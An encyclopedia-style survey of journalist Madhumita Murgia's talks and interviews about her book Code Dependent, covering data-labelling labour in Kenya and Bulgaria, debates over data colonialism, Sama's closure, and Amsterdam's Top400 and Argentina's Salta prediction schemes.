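# Madhumita Murgia's talks and interviews on "Code Dependent"

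## The book, its author and the record of her talks

Madhumita Murgia is a British-Indian journalist and the artificial intelligence editor of the Financial Times (FT). Her first book, *Code Dependent: Living in the Shadow of AI*, follows people whose jobs, medical care or dealings with the authorities changed once an AI system became involved. Picador published it in Britain on 21 March 2024, and Henry Holt published it in the United States on 18 June. It was shortlisted for the first Women's Prize for Non-Fiction. Murgia has since argued its case in podcasts, university lectures and press interviews and at festivals, where she returns to three main arguments. The first is that the people who supply AI companies with data and labour see little of the profit, a pattern that some scholars call data colonialism. The second concerns agency, meaning a person's power to understand, question and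 change a decision that affects them. The third concerns regulation, and what ordinary people can demand of those who build and buy AI.

### From immunology to the Financial Times

Murgia studied biology and clinical immunology at Oxford and then worked on HIV vaccines, according to *'Code Dependent'* (2024), a feature in the Indian magazine The Week. The Hindu's *Madhumita Murgia on her book Code Dependent* reports that she told an audience in Bangalore she left science because she "didn't make a very good scientist in practice" and found the work lonely. After a master's degree in journalism, she joined the technology magazine Wired in 2012. She later ran technology coverage at the Daily Telegraph, moved to the FT in about 2016 and became its first AI editor in January 2023. She told the editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy, that the FT's editor, Roula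 Khalaf, had decided just before ChatGPT appeared that the paper needed a single global plan for covering AI. The full transcript of that interview is in Hendrix (2024), *Finding the Humanity in an Automated World*.

Her interest in the subject began with data brokers, companies that collect traces of people's online lives and sell profiles based on them. For a 2014 article, she asked an advertising-technology start-up to decode the profile these companies held on her. The book opens with that investigation before turning to her reporting, which starts in Kenya.

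### How the book is built

The idea for the book came to Murgia around 2020, while she was on maternity leave. In Patel and Murgia's *Exploring The Human Stories Behind AI*, a podcast interview for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, she recalled that technology journalists, herself included, described software and the people who made it but seldom asked what would happen to the teachers, lawyers or writers who had to live with it. So she looked for ordinary people whose lives AI had already changed, and found about a dozen in ten countries. (SXSW London's *Madhumita Murgia*, a biographical note from 2026, counts nine countries and eight translations.) She started writing before ChatGPT existed and finished the manuscript about two months after its release in November 2022, so most of the systems in the book are older and simpler than a chatbot, such as software that scores, ranks, matches or diagnoses.

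The chapters move from the individual to the state, and each starts with a person. The book begins in Kenya, with data workers who label images and text, because the making of an AI system starts there. Later chapters feature a doctor in rural India, a mother in Amsterdam, an Uber Eats courier in Pittsburgh and a British poet. China is the example at the national level, and the final chapter covers creativity and generative AI. Murgia then closes at the Vatican, at a meeting of Catholic, Jewish and Muslim leaders with governments and technology companies. Some reviewers found this an odd ending. She defended it to Hendrix by citing a rabbi she met there, who told her that religious leaders had made terrible mistakes because power corrupted them. She sees a similar concentration of power in the technology companies. The end of the book also includes the ten questions, a checklist for anyone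 who makes, buys or is subject to an AI system.

Murgia deliberately avoided centring the book on Silicon Valley. At *Living in the Shadow of AI and Data*, an event at the research institute Data & Society, she said that she wanted "to step away from the microcosm of Silicon Valley" and compare how different cultures encounter the same technology. She also told Hendrix that people without technical training feel locked out of the conversation about AI, and that a story about someone like themselves helps them join it. She is also partly correcting her own past approach, since she remembers that Wired looked at new inventions through rose-coloured spectacles when she worked there.

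Silicon Valley remains part of her argument. ThePrint's *'Neither artificial, nor intelligent'*, a news report of her talk at the British Council in New Delhi, describes her returning repeatedly to the small, homogeneous group in California whose decisions affect everyone who uses AI. The book looks at that group from the perspective of the people affected by its decisions.

Murgia told Hendrix that she is now "much more of a realist", having once tended, as a scientist and then as a Wired reporter, to expect solutions from new technology. A few weeks later she told Hiten Patel, the Oliver Wyman host, that she was "not at all pessimistic" about where AI would lead. She also told Patel that most of the cases she examined ended in harm, even where the people who introduced the system meant well, so "realist" does not mean that the book samples good and bad outcomes evenly. She is a realist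 in her own sense because she puts much of the blame for those failures on how institutions use AI, which leaves room for the same kind of tool to do good elsewhere. She offers the Indian doctor's tuberculosis software as a case where it might.

Her publisher describes the book more darkly than she does. On its sales page, *Code Dependent* (2024), Pan Macmillan warns that AI can leave people feeling that they no longer control their own lives, and can destroy their "illusion of free will". Many hosts copied these lines into their announcements, so they appear throughout the record of her talks but are not evidence of what she said.

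### Where she spoke and what survives

The most useful transcripts are Hendrix's, from the day of American publication, and Oliver Wyman's, because they let a reader follow her reasoning from question to answer. A third transcript needs more caution. It covers *The Long Shadow of AI, with Madhumita Murgia* (2024), a 49-minute conversation with Carl Miller, a researcher on social media, for the talks organisation Intelligence Squared. A machine produced the version that circulates online, which misspells her first name as "Madumita" in the opening lines. It is good enough to paraphrase, but anyone quoting it should go back to the audio and check every name.

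Several other talks have a recording and at most a short summary. The earliest, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Code Dependent* (2024), took place two weeks before the book went on sale. LSE's *What it means to be human in a world changed by AI* (2024) was an hour-and-a-half event for a general audience at the London School of Economics, and the event page has both audio and video. Suri and Murgia (2024), *Madhumita Murgia on Addressing Unintended Harms of AI*, is an episode of the Carnegie Endowment's podcast on India; the written notes stress fair wages for data workers and the power of a few large companies. The American host Tammy Haddad interviewed her for *Madhumita Murgia, the Financial Times' AI editor, on the ethical implications* (2024). An excerpt from her evening event with the lawyer Vidushi Marda at the Bangalore International Centre (2024) is available as a podcast, Bangalore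 International Centre's *Echoes of AI*. Always Take Notes' *Madhumita Murgia, journalist and author* is an episode of a podcast about writing and deals as much with her change of career as with AI.

For other talks, the record is other people's notes. At Off the Shelf, a literary festival in Sheffield, Murgia read aloud a passage about a data worker and asked for "more plurality" in the debate, according to a review in the student paper Forge Press. The reviewer gave the evening three stars out of five, complaining that she spent much of it arguing that AI is not evil in itself but needs regulation and careful watching, which few would dispute, and too little on the realities behind it. The criticism applies to festival talks in general, since an hour on stage favours the thesis over the reporting that supports it. The printed interviews, in Esquire, Publishers Weekly and LSE Business Review,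 help fill in what the talks leave out.

The other events of 2024 are known only from announcements. They include the Cambridge Literary Festival (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Gina Neff hosts Madhumita Murgia for the Cambridge Literary Festival* (2024)), a book talk at Microsoft with one of the company's vice-presidents for government affairs, and an evening at Pi Capital (2024). Wilderness Festival's *Madhumita Murgia* advertises a festival talk, and The Idler's *Madhumita Murgia on AI* advertises an online conversation. Her biographies mention frequent appearances on the BBC's Today programme and Sky News, but no dated broadcast about the book can be found.

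A second group of events followed in 2026, and most were billed more hopefully. Hay Festival's *Is AI Making Us Stupid?* (2026) still had a worry in its title, and featured Murgia alongside Nate Soares, co-author of a book that predicts human extinction from advanced AI. But SXSW London's *Building human-centred futures with AI* (2026) promised "pragmatic hope", and the Royal Society's *In conversation* (2026) opened with an animated FT film, written by Murgia, about good uses of AI in health care, the environment and culture. (London Talks' listing, *In conversation* (2026), gives the date as 30 June.) The discussion after the film was about AI that works "for the many, not the few", whereas the book complains that AI fails to do so.

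| Date | Host and interviewer | Format | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2024 | Oxford Internet Institute, Felix Simon | University talk | Recording |
| 22 March 2024 | Intelligence Squared, Carl Miller | Podcast | Recording, machine-made transcript |
| 27 March 2024 | LSE, Kenneth Benoit | Public lecture | Audio and video |
| 20 April 2024 | Cambridge Literary Festival, Gina Neff | Festival conversation | Notice only |
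| April 2024 | Microsoft, Nanna-Louise Linde and Janosch Delcker | Company book talk | Notice only |
| 4 May 2024 | Bangalore International Centre, Vidushi Marda | Public conversation | Recorded excerpt, press report |
| 22 May 2024 | Pi Capital | Members' event | Notice only |
| 23 May 2024 | Carnegie's Interpreting India, Anirudh Suri | Podcast | Recording, summary |
| 18 June 2024 | Tech Policy Press, Justin Hendrix | Podcast | Recording, full transcript |
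| 27 June 2024 | Tammy Haddad | Podcast | Recording, short summary |
| July 2024 (recorded) | Oliver Wyman, Hiten Patel | Podcast | Recording, transcript |
| 13 October 2024 | Off the Shelf, Sheffield | Festival talk | Student review |
| 14 November 2024 | Data & Society, Ranjit Singh, with Armin Samii | Public conversation | Event page with a quotation |
| May 2026 | Hay Festival, with Bartlett, Krotoski and Soares | Panel | Festival's online archive |
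| 1 June 2026 | SXSW London, Juliet Riddell, with Liam Young | Conversation | Notice only |
| 30 June 2026 | Royal Society, Juliet Riddell, with Alison Noble | Film and discussion | Notice only |

### Her roles on Tech Tonic

Murgia also appears on Tech Tonic, the FT's technology podcast, where her role changes from one series to the next. In late 2023, months before the book came out, she and her colleague John Thornhill presented five episodes on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The trailer of 31 October, Financial Times' *Coming soon* (2023), set out the questions: whether such a system would bring existential risk or "a new renaissance", whether it would be ethical to build a conscious machine, and how intelligent present systems are. For the first episode, Financial Times' *Superintelligent AI*, the pair interviewed Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field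 who is worried about superintelligence, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, who is not. They also spoke to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. The linguist Emily Bender appeared in a later episode on the utopians. Timnit Gebru, founder of an independent AI research institute, was a guest on another episode, about an influential futurist mailing list, the Extropians.

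A presenter's questions are poor evidence of what the presenter believes. Yudkowsky's alarm and LeCun's calm are their own views. Murgia took a side only as an author, when she told Hendrix in June 2024 that people seem more comfortable discussing a far-off catastrophe than the damage AI already does. This doesn't contradict her coverage of the dispute, since a newspaper editor can cover a dispute at length and still think it gets too much attention.

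She returned as a guest on 13 May 2026. In the Financial Times' *AI Labs* (2026), the host, Murad Ahmed, asked her and Stephen Morris, the paper's San Francisco bureau chief, whether Google could catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, given its cash, its own chips and its researchers. The discussion is beat reporting on competition between companies, so it would be a poor source for the theses of *Code Dependent*.

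In her third role, as interviewer, Murgia questioned the writer Alain de Botton at the FT Weekend Festival on 5 September 2026 about whether AI could help people to understand themselves and each other. The Financial Times' *FT Tech Tonic* carries the half-hour conversation. The hopeful premise came from the session, and the answers from de Botton. Her own remarks on AI and intimacy have been less hopeful. She told her New Delhi audience that it would be "a horrible future" if machines made up bedtime stories for children, a prospect that someone in Silicon Valley had looked forward to. The FT publishes transcripts of *Tech Tonic* on its website, so it is easy to check who said what.

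### One case, two audiences

Murgia adjusts her message to her audience, as her use of one case shows. She told both the Oliver Wyman listeners and the audience in New Delhi about Amsterdam, where the authorities used software to predict which children would turn to crime.

Murgia spoke to Patel, whose listeners work in business, about the Amsterdam families, then personnel departments, and then software that performs about as well as a junior consultant or a graduate reporter. She asked where firms will get their experts if they stop giving that work to beginners. She also said people should try chatbots themselves, even on a child's party invitation, because nobody can criticise a tool without knowing what it does.

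In New Delhi, Murgia moved from the same case to politics. She argued that developers release AI as soon as they have built it, whereas the American military used the internet long before the public did, which left time for rules and safeguards. She then discussed who owns the technology and whose values it carries. In her view, AI could serve human welfare if power were less concentrated and all sections of society had a part in the decisions.

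Interviewers and reporters account for some of this difference. Patel asked Murgia how she used AI in her own job, a question unlikely to prompt a speech on global inequality. ThePrint's report covers only a selection from a longer evening. Murgia's core message stays the same. In June she asked Hendrix who "holds the pen" when an automated decision goes wrong, and in July she asked Patel the same question in almost identical words.

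## Data colonialism: who supplies the data and labour, and who gains

Murgia gave her clearest account of data colonialism in a June 2024 Esquire interview, *How To Take Back Your Life From AI*. She credited the term to the academics Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, and compared the present with British rule in India. She said colonial powers extracted raw materials and harmed the people who lived where they found them, and technology companies now do something similar with data "rather than oil or cotton". In India, Argentina, Kenya and Bulgaria, she had seen Silicon Valley firms use local people to build systems worth enormous sums, but those people never received the full benefit.

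Couldry and Mejias define data colonialism more broadly. In 2024 they told Anna D'Alton of the LSE Review of Books that it is an emerging social order in which elites are once again trying to take the world's resources for themselves. The old colonialism took land, resources and labour, while the new one takes people's daily lives in the form of data. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they argue that "colonialism" is not just a metaphor here, and that the taking of data is on a par with the land grab that began European colonialism. On their account it can happen to anyone, anywhere, including someone relaxing with friends. In *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (2025), they applied the idea to the American government.

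Murgia adds paid labour. A woman in Nairobi who draws boxes around cars in a video is selling her time, not data about her own life, since the footage comes from someone else's drive. Couldry and Mejias do mention such workers, such as the people in the Philippines who remove violent videos from YouTube for very low wages, but their theory is mainly about data that companies take from everybody. In her talks, Murgia treats the two as one issue, although they call for different remedies. Unpaid data raises questions of consent and ownership, while low-paid labelling raises much older ones about wages, contracts and unions. She conceded to Esquire that the labelling business follows "a standard outsourcing model".

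### From raw data to finished product

The supply chain starts with data people produce, such as text, photographs on Instagram, voice recordings from Amazon's Alexa and video from cars. Many AI systems can learn from this data only after workers label what it contains, for example by outlining each pedestrian in a street scene or sorting a snippet of text into a category. Murgia went to see this work in Nairobi, Sofia and Buenos Aires.

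An outsourcing firm usually stands between the worker and the AI company. In Nairobi the firm was Sama, which is based in San Francisco and recruited many of its labellers from Kibera, one of Nairobi's poorest settlements. *How Vulnerable Low-Wage Workers Power AI Algorithms*, an excerpt from the book, names rivals including Scale AI, Appen and iMerit, and cites an estimate that the industry will be worth $17 billion by 2030. The AI company sets the task, and its engineers use the labelled data to train a model, which ends up in a product such as Tesla's self-driving system, an online shop or ChatGPT.

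Murgia found secrecy throughout the supply chain, usually imposed by the clients. Meta, for example, had Sama's workers sign non-disclosure agreements. Many labellers didn't know whose system they were training, and Murgia told Publishers Weekly that they don't realise there is a trillion-dollar company at the other end. She told Hendrix that those who did know could not tell their families or even a lawyer.

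Some of the work needs expertise. Displaced Syrian doctors trained software that helps diagnose prostate cancer in Britain, and unemployed graduates in Venezuela sorted fashion products for shopping sites. Murgia also argues that labellers are training systems that will eventually take over their work. None of the dozens of workers she interviewed over two years was aware of this.

### What the jobs gave and what they withheld

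Nearly every labeller Murgia met in Nairobi had come from manual work. She told Helena Vieira of LSE Business Review that they had sold chicken patties on the street, cleaned houses or worked on building sites. They had often dropped out of education because they could not afford university. Labelling jobs gave them sick pay and let them put children through school, pay their parents' medical bills or move to a better home, even if it was still in Kibera. Iyer (2024), in *Time To Hold Big-Tech Accountable For Using Cheap Labour In Artificial Intelligence*, quotes one labelling company's estimate that it had lifted 50,000 people in East Africa out of poverty, counting workers' dependants.

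Murgia contrasts this with how little say the workers had. Managers in Nairobi set how much each person had to label in an hour and how many breaks they could take, and workers were not allowed to raise issues. She saw little chance for the workers to rise beyond the local minimum.

Conditions in Sofia at first looked better. The labellers were freelancers who worked from home with little pressure from targets, and most were women who had fled wars in the Middle East. Murgia called the job "very uplifting". One labeller, Heba, came from Iraq and supported a husband and three children. She liked to work in the evenings, but the company brought in a shift system that stopped her from working at night. Her hourly rate and the work stayed the same, but she lost the flexible hours that had made the job attractive. Heba thought this was unfair and complained directly to the client. The platform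 suspended her for a month for doing so, and she lost her income for that time.

Murgia told Iyer that workers like these were not "being mistreated" and that she had not found a toxic environment. She was judging only the labellers she was able to meet. She writes that she struggled to find a company that would let her talk to its workers without much interference, and a company that agrees to this probably has less to hide than one that refuses. Sama's content moderators, who checked posts for Facebook rather than labelling data, describe much worse conditions. The Guardian's *Meet Mercy and Anita* (2024) follows a Meta moderator at an outsourced office in Nairobi whose work included reviewing a video of a fatal car crash. The moderator had to deal with one item every 55 seconds through a ten-hour shift, or about 650 a day.

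### What labellers earn, and the $3,000 shoe

Murgia quotes several hourly rates, and they don't always refer to the same people.

| Interview | Hourly pay | Place | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Squared, March 2024 | $2 | Africa, Asia and Latin America | A common complaint about low pay, which she thought too simple |
| Iyer, March 2024 | $4 | Developing countries | Perhaps the local market rate, but below a fair global wage |
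| Vieira, 2024 | About $3 | Nairobi | The minimum living wage |
| Vieira, 2024 | $4 | Sofia | A "global minimum wage" for freelancers |
| Hendrix, June 2024 | $4 | Developing countries | A cap on what workers can earn |
| Esquire, June 2024 | $2.50 | Developing countries | A living wage, set against the price of a Tesla |

The figures Murgia gave Vieira are the best to cite because only they are for specific cities. The others are round numbers from conversation.

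Other reporters have found lower pay. The Guardian's headline figure for African data workers in July 2024 was just over a dollar an hour. 404 Media's later report from Nairobi, *AI Is African Intelligence*, follows people who find work through online platforms and subcontractors. Some earn "as little as a few dollars a day", according to a passage that Digital Humanities Now republished. An eight-hour day at Murgia's Nairobi rate would pay $24. The gap probably reflects the kind of job, since Sama's office staff had a fixed wage and benefits, while a platform worker may have neither. Murgia's figures seem to describe better-paid data work.

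To show how little of the wealth reaches these workers, Murgia borrows a comparison from a lawyer in Kenya who represents some of them. Someone in an Asian factory stitches a Gucci shoe for $2 an hour, without knowing it will sell for $3,000. The shoe's price equals 1,500 hours of work at that wage, or 1,200 hours (thirty 40-hour weeks) at the $2.50 an hour she quoted to Esquire.

The calculation shows how unaffordable the product is for the person who helped make it, but not how much that person contributed or how much profit anyone made. The $3,000 also has to cover leather, shops, advertising and tax, and no shoe takes 1,200 hours to make. A fairer measure would be the labour cost of a single shoe as a share of its price. If the stitching took ten hours (an invented figure), the worker would get $25, which is less than one per cent.

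With AI the share is harder to work out, because a company pays once to have a video labelled and can then use the result in every car it sells. The labelling may add very little to the cost of each car. This partly supports Murgia's case, since a company that sells enough cars could double the wage at little extra cost per car. But it also means that a product's value does not by itself raise wages. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies data work, told Murgia that these workers depend so heavily on their jobs that they do whatever the client says. Murgia adds that labelling firms compete to charge the least. Under those conditions, pay depends on what a rival firm would charge, regardless of the car's price.

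Managers also defended low pay to Murgia by saying that local wages and prices would be distorted if labellers from Kibera suddenly earned far more than their neighbours. She told Intelligence Squared that she doubted this, but she gave no evidence and pointed out that she is not an economist. One employer seems unlikely to have that effect in a city of more than four million people, though a sharp rise in pay might affect a single neighbourhood. A more serious risk is that the client would move its work to a cheaper country.

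Murgia's own standard for fair pay is much higher than a living wage. She asked Iyer why someone in India should earn less than someone in New Orleans for the same job. She doesn't put a number on fair pay, which is the subject of one of the ten questions at the end of the book.

### Sama's collapse and the workers' response

Since the book came out, Sama has lost its main client, Meta, and begun to shut down. It started labelling data for Meta in 2017, and by 2019 its Nairobi office was also moderating Facebook content for all of Africa, according to the technology site Tech-ish. The moderation contract ended in 2023 amid lawsuits over working conditions, psychological harm and union-busting. Meta tried to stop the moderators from suing it in Kenya, but the Court of Appeal ruled against the company in September 2024, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws. The 184 former moderators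 are still waiting for a decision, which the court postponed again in February 2026.

Sama had kept the labelling work. In April 2026 AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reported that Meta had ended that contract too. Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees after Facebook parent Meta ends Nairobi office* gives the exact number of jobs lost and Sama's defence that it gave staff living wages, medical cover and on-site counselling. Seven months later Sama told its creditors that it was liquidating, a story Perrigo (2026) broke for TIME in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

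These events support Murgia's claim that labellers have almost no bargaining power, since more than a thousand people lost their jobs because of one client's decision. They give less reason to hope that lawsuits will improve the work, because Sama blamed lawsuits for its closure. Meta's own liability also matters more now, since a company in liquidation may have little left to pay damages. The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, wants compensation for data workers and tighter rules for outsourcing firms, Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged*. Thirty former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

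Kenyan labellers have begun to organise. Ten of them formed a collective at the end of 2023. They wanted to start a trade union, but this proved difficult in Kenya, so they founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025 instead. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports that it gained 800 members within months. Most keep their membership secret because they fear reprisals from the platforms. Kalia (2026), in *Data work under Big Tech is a form of modern slavery*, interviewed two of its organisers, one of whom had started out at Sama. They want to join forces with workers in India and the Philippines, which would make it harder for clients to play one country off against another. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court has also ruled that outsourced workers may join unions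 and benefit from collective agreements.

### Is it colonialism?

Low pay and secrecy can be unjust without being colonial, and several scholars doubt that the word fits. The media scholars Segura and Waisbord objected that data companies don't use the brutal physical violence of colonial rule, and that "data extractivism" would be a more accurate name. In their 2021 paper, Couldry and Mejias accept this difference but reply that violence was only one of the colonial rulers' methods, alongside law and supposedly scientific record-keeping. They argue that the enterprise was colonial because a few people claimed a right to the world's resources.

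This reply preserves the term, but if colonialism can do without conquest and forced labour, the word loses much of the moral force that makes the comparison so striking in a talk. Calzati makes the related argument in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as a fixed essence and neglect its history. Another critic they discuss, Antonio Casilli, warns that careless use of the word turns formerly colonised countries into passive victims. Murgia's reporting mostly avoids that mistake, since Heba and the Kenyan lawyers act for themselves.

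The comparison with colonialism is weakest for paid labellers, who chose these jobs over harder ones, even if, as Murgia says, they had few other options. It works better as a description of where the money goes. Murgia also differs from the theorists Couldry and Mejias on what to do. She asks for better pay and labour rights, whereas they told D'Alton that regulation is unlikely ever to be enough unless the wider economic order changes.

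### Companies that resemble states

Murgia extends the colonial comparison from workers to governments. She got the idea from Cori Crider, a lawyer who once represented prisoners at Guantanamo Bay and now brings cases about algorithms. Crider had been reading about the East India Company and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, and about how companies come to behave like states while states come to rely on them. Murgia told Esquire that the oil company played a role in the Iranian coup "in the '70s", but the coup took place in 1953, two years after Iran nationalised its oil industry.

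Cloud companies resemble the East India Company in the dependence they create, although they don't govern territory or keep armies as it did. Murgia's examples show several degrees of this dependence. Paola Ricaurte, a Mexican researcher whom Murgia interviewed, said the Mexican government relied on Google to collect its own data during the pandemic. Ricaurte founded a network on data colonialism with Couldry and Mejias, so her account is not independent of the theory. Murgia told Intelligence Squared that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide much of the infrastructure for health care in India. In Britain, the American data company Palantir has won a large contract to handle data for the National Health Service.

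A government can in principle replace a supplier when a contract ends, though doing so may be slow and expensive. University researchers have less choice. Murgia said that public grants no longer pay for the computing power needed to build a large language model, so many academics now work part-time for the companies. She worries that if only people inside profit-making firms understand these systems, nobody independent can check them. She made an exception for China, where the state holds vast amounts of data and can build its own technology. She did not think the West's position was hopeless, provided that governments learn to use the companies' expertise while protecting their citizens' data.

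Competition law is one way to limit the companies' power. Murgia told Esquire that the US Federal Trade Commission was asking whether control of cloud computing gave a few firms an unfair advantage in AI, and that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was looking at Microsoft's links with OpenAI and the French start-up Mistral. She expected plenty of new businesses to build on the largest models, but could not see how a newcomer would compete in making such models, given the money, data and infrastructure required.

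Governments can also come to depend on technology companies for jobs. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing work so badly that it has in effect taken Meta's side in a lawsuit over the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. The petitioners allege that Meta's algorithms spread hatred during the war. Gunmen killed one petitioner's father, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, after a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan. Gathimba's article is an opinion piece, but if she is right, Kenya's case fits Murgia's historical comparison better than any cloud contract does, because the government would be favouring a foreign company over people seeking justice in its own courts.

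## Agency: what happens to people when software judges them

Murgia had written for years about AI's technical flaws. She told The Week that, to her surprise, the people in her book suffered less from those flaws than from "the human failures in how we implement it". Institutions trusted the systems too much, had no plan for mistakes and made nobody accountable for them. The people being judged had no say in the decisions and often could not find out the reasons for them, which Murgia described as a loss of agency.

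Murgia's conclusion, as she told Vieira, is hopeful: the real faults are human error, weak regulation and institutional bias, which people do understand, so nobody has to repair a technology that few people understand. She criticizes techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can largely solve a social problem. She told Hendrix that this belief does damage because people tend to trust a computer over a person, so nobody catches a statistical system's errors, and they spread further than one official's mistakes would.

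One difficulty in testing Murgia's claim is that it is always possible to blame the institution, which chose the faulty system and could have tested it first. Some faults lie in the design. Dutch police dropped a tool that predicted which individuals would become violent. In Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*, the surveillance scholar Marc Schuilenburg complained that the tool's risk factors were ten years old and nobody had ever revisited them. It is fairer to ask, case by case, whether better software would have prevented the harm.

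### Amsterdam's two lists

In Murgia's account, the mayor's office in Amsterdam wanted to find young people who might go on to commit serious crimes, and to help their families early. It drew up two risk lists. She told Vieira that the first was of people with a criminal record, though not necessarily for anything serious, and that the second was mostly their siblings. Parents learned by letter that a child was on a list. Most of the children were boys from immigrant families, particularly Moroccan ones, and many had single mothers.

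Murgia told Intelligence Squared that the boys then got the opposite of help. Police officers learned their names, called out to them in public and kept stopping them. A boy who had played truant or committed a small offence began to feel that he had already done something bad and might as well do more. Drug gangs knew the police were watching these boys and used this to force some of them into crime.

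Diana, a single mother, had two sons on a list and did not know why. The officials who came to her home made her feel it was her fault. Eventually she wrote to the mayor, and the city gave her a counsellor. She found this helpful and no longer thinks the scheme is all bad.

Official records differ from Murgia's account in several details. The Top600, which began in 2011, is a list of repeat offenders in robbery, burglary and serious violence. The Top400 followed a few years later for people aged 12 to 23 whom the city thought likely to commit similar crimes. The mayor, Femke Halsema, defended the Top400 in a letter to the city council, *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak* (2022). She wrote that entry required at least two arrests, one of them for a serious crime, and three other warning signs, such as truancy or violence at home. Courts had already ordered supervision or treatment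 for 88% of that year's newcomers. Murgia's phrase "little bit of trouble" understates this, at least for the later years.

The second list was not made up mainly of siblings either. The justice minister told parliament, in reply to questions from Leijten, Kwint and colleagues (2022), *Vragen van de leden Leijten, Kwint en Van Nispen*, that siblings went on a list only if they met the criteria themselves. But PILP's *Top400* (2022) shows that care agencies routinely screened the younger siblings of everyone on the list. The researcher Fieke Jansen wrote the study for PILP, a Dutch public-interest litigation group, from more than 4,000 pages of city documents.

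A larger correction concerns Murgia's statement to Patel that the city's algorithm used machine learning. The police had a predictive tool, ProKid+, which estimated the risk of a future robbery from their records on a child and the child's address and associates. The city used it once, in July 2016, to add 125 young people to the Top400. According to the minister, ProKid+ did not learn from data by itself and so was not AI. Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group, says the tool was used for two years, perhaps because anyone who joined the list stayed for at least that long. For everyone else on the list, analysts counted arrests, school reports and court orders against fixed criteria and checked each name by hand, as the city explains in the Algorithm Register's *Person-centred approach*.

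The Amsterdam case therefore illustrates Murgia's central claim well, although it is a weak example of AI going wrong. Most of the boys got onto the list through a checklist that a clerk could have applied by hand, and better software would not have spared them the stigma. Money mattered too, because the city had paid for 400 places and never filled them. Jansen found a note in which someone asked whether the city could loosen the criteria. Halsema denies that political pressure ever loosened them.

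ProKid+ made matters worse in one respect, because staff could not explain its choices. Some of the 125 had committed no serious offence. Jansen found an internal briefing that told staff not to mention the tool or a child's likelihood of offending to parents. Halsema wrote that the city had explained to families why their children were on the list. She said it gave up ProKid+ because families found its weighting of risk factors hard to follow. She also conceded that parents had lacked information and involvement, especially in the early years.

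### Did the prediction come true?

Murgia calls the lists a self-fulfilling prophecy. This could mean that officers who watch a boy more closely record more of what he does, even if he does nothing new, or that the attention changes him, so that he commits crimes he would otherwise have avoided. Jansen's documents support the first reading. A city case worker reported that police constantly asked one boy for identification. Another said that when officers stopped someone over a missing bicycle light, they still saw him as a Top400 member. Police records were also a factor in when a person could leave the list, so extra stops could keep him on it longer.

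The best evidence on behaviour comes from a study by the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, *The effectiveness of the Top600 programme* (Beijersbergen, Tollenaar and colleagues, 2023). The researchers compared 516 people who joined the list between 2012 and 2015 with 709 similar offenders who narrowly missed it or never started the programme. They matched members of the two groups on age and criminal history, allowed for time in prison, and counted new criminal cases. Both groups reoffended less often than before, but the listed group improved less. Its rate of serious crime stayed the same, while the other group's fell.

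The programme failed to reduce reoffending and may have increased it. The researchers found close matches for only 43% of the people on the list, and these were the less serious offenders. Looser matching that covered up to 90% gave the same result. The researchers also warn of a "surveillance paradox", in which people on a list have more recorded crime because the police watch them more. They could not separate this effect from a real change in behaviour.

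The study also does not test Murgia's account of the Top400 directly. On average, the people in it were 24 when they joined and already had twelve criminal cases behind them, though a fifth were minors. One child on the Top600 was Damien Sardjoe, whom police listed at 14, according to The Star's *Pushback against AI policing in Europe heats up over racism fears* (2021).

Diana's change of mind fits other testimony. For *In gesprek met* (2023), Hofstra and Buysse interviewed 14 people who were or had been on one of the lists. Most valued a case worker who supported them, sorted out debts quickly and treated them as human beings. They also disliked the label, and said that police often stopped them without good reason because of it. The programme commissioned the study and its case workers helped to recruit the interviewees, most of whom had cooperated, so the findings are probably biased in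 the scheme's favour. Even so, the interviewees liked and disliked much the same things as Diana.

Both lists were due to end in their old form in 2026. The mayor announced a replacement in February 2025 and dropped the aim of keeping siblings out of crime because it could stigmatise them, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025). Gemeente Amstelveen's *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter from a neighbouring town that takes part, explains that police, care workers and other partners will nominate people, regularly review whether each still belongs in the scheme, and consult a panel that includes parents and people with experience of the lists.

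Campaigners won less than they wanted. Bits of Freedom's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026) recounts that the city agreed to stop street coaches from secretly observing listed teenagers and to limit the information schools passed on. Halsema refused a settlement that would have covered the people ProKid+ had selected. Bits of Freedom dropped its planned lawsuit, partly because the city's concessions had weakened the case.

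### Salta: a forecast with no help behind it

In Salta, in northern Argentina, a local official who had worked as a data scientist built a system with Microsoft to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. He believed early pregnancy pushed girls into work and kept their families poor, and that the government could use the predictions to decide where to send help. Many of the families were indigenous and lived in poor districts of a strongly Catholic area. Abortion was illegal in Argentina until the end of 2020.

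Murgia found that the project stopped when the official left government, nobody used the data, and the girls' lives did not improve. She had expected something dark, such as officials on a doorstep telling parents about their 14-year-old's future. The official founded a start-up to sell the idea to governments elsewhere in Latin America and in Africa. Murgia suggested that Microsoft may have gained some experience of working with public authorities.

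An older woman, a longtime resident of one of the districts, walked Murgia through it with a local councillor. The rains were coming, the roads were bad, and young people had nowhere to meet. Murgia contrasted these needs with politicians' taste for "shiny solutions" and said the district needed more social workers.

Part of the resident's point is that ranking families adds little where a whole district lacks decent roads and services, because everyone there needs much the same things. Ranking helps when a few families need something that the rest do not. Murgia does accept that statistics might help a council with little money decide where to send its staff.

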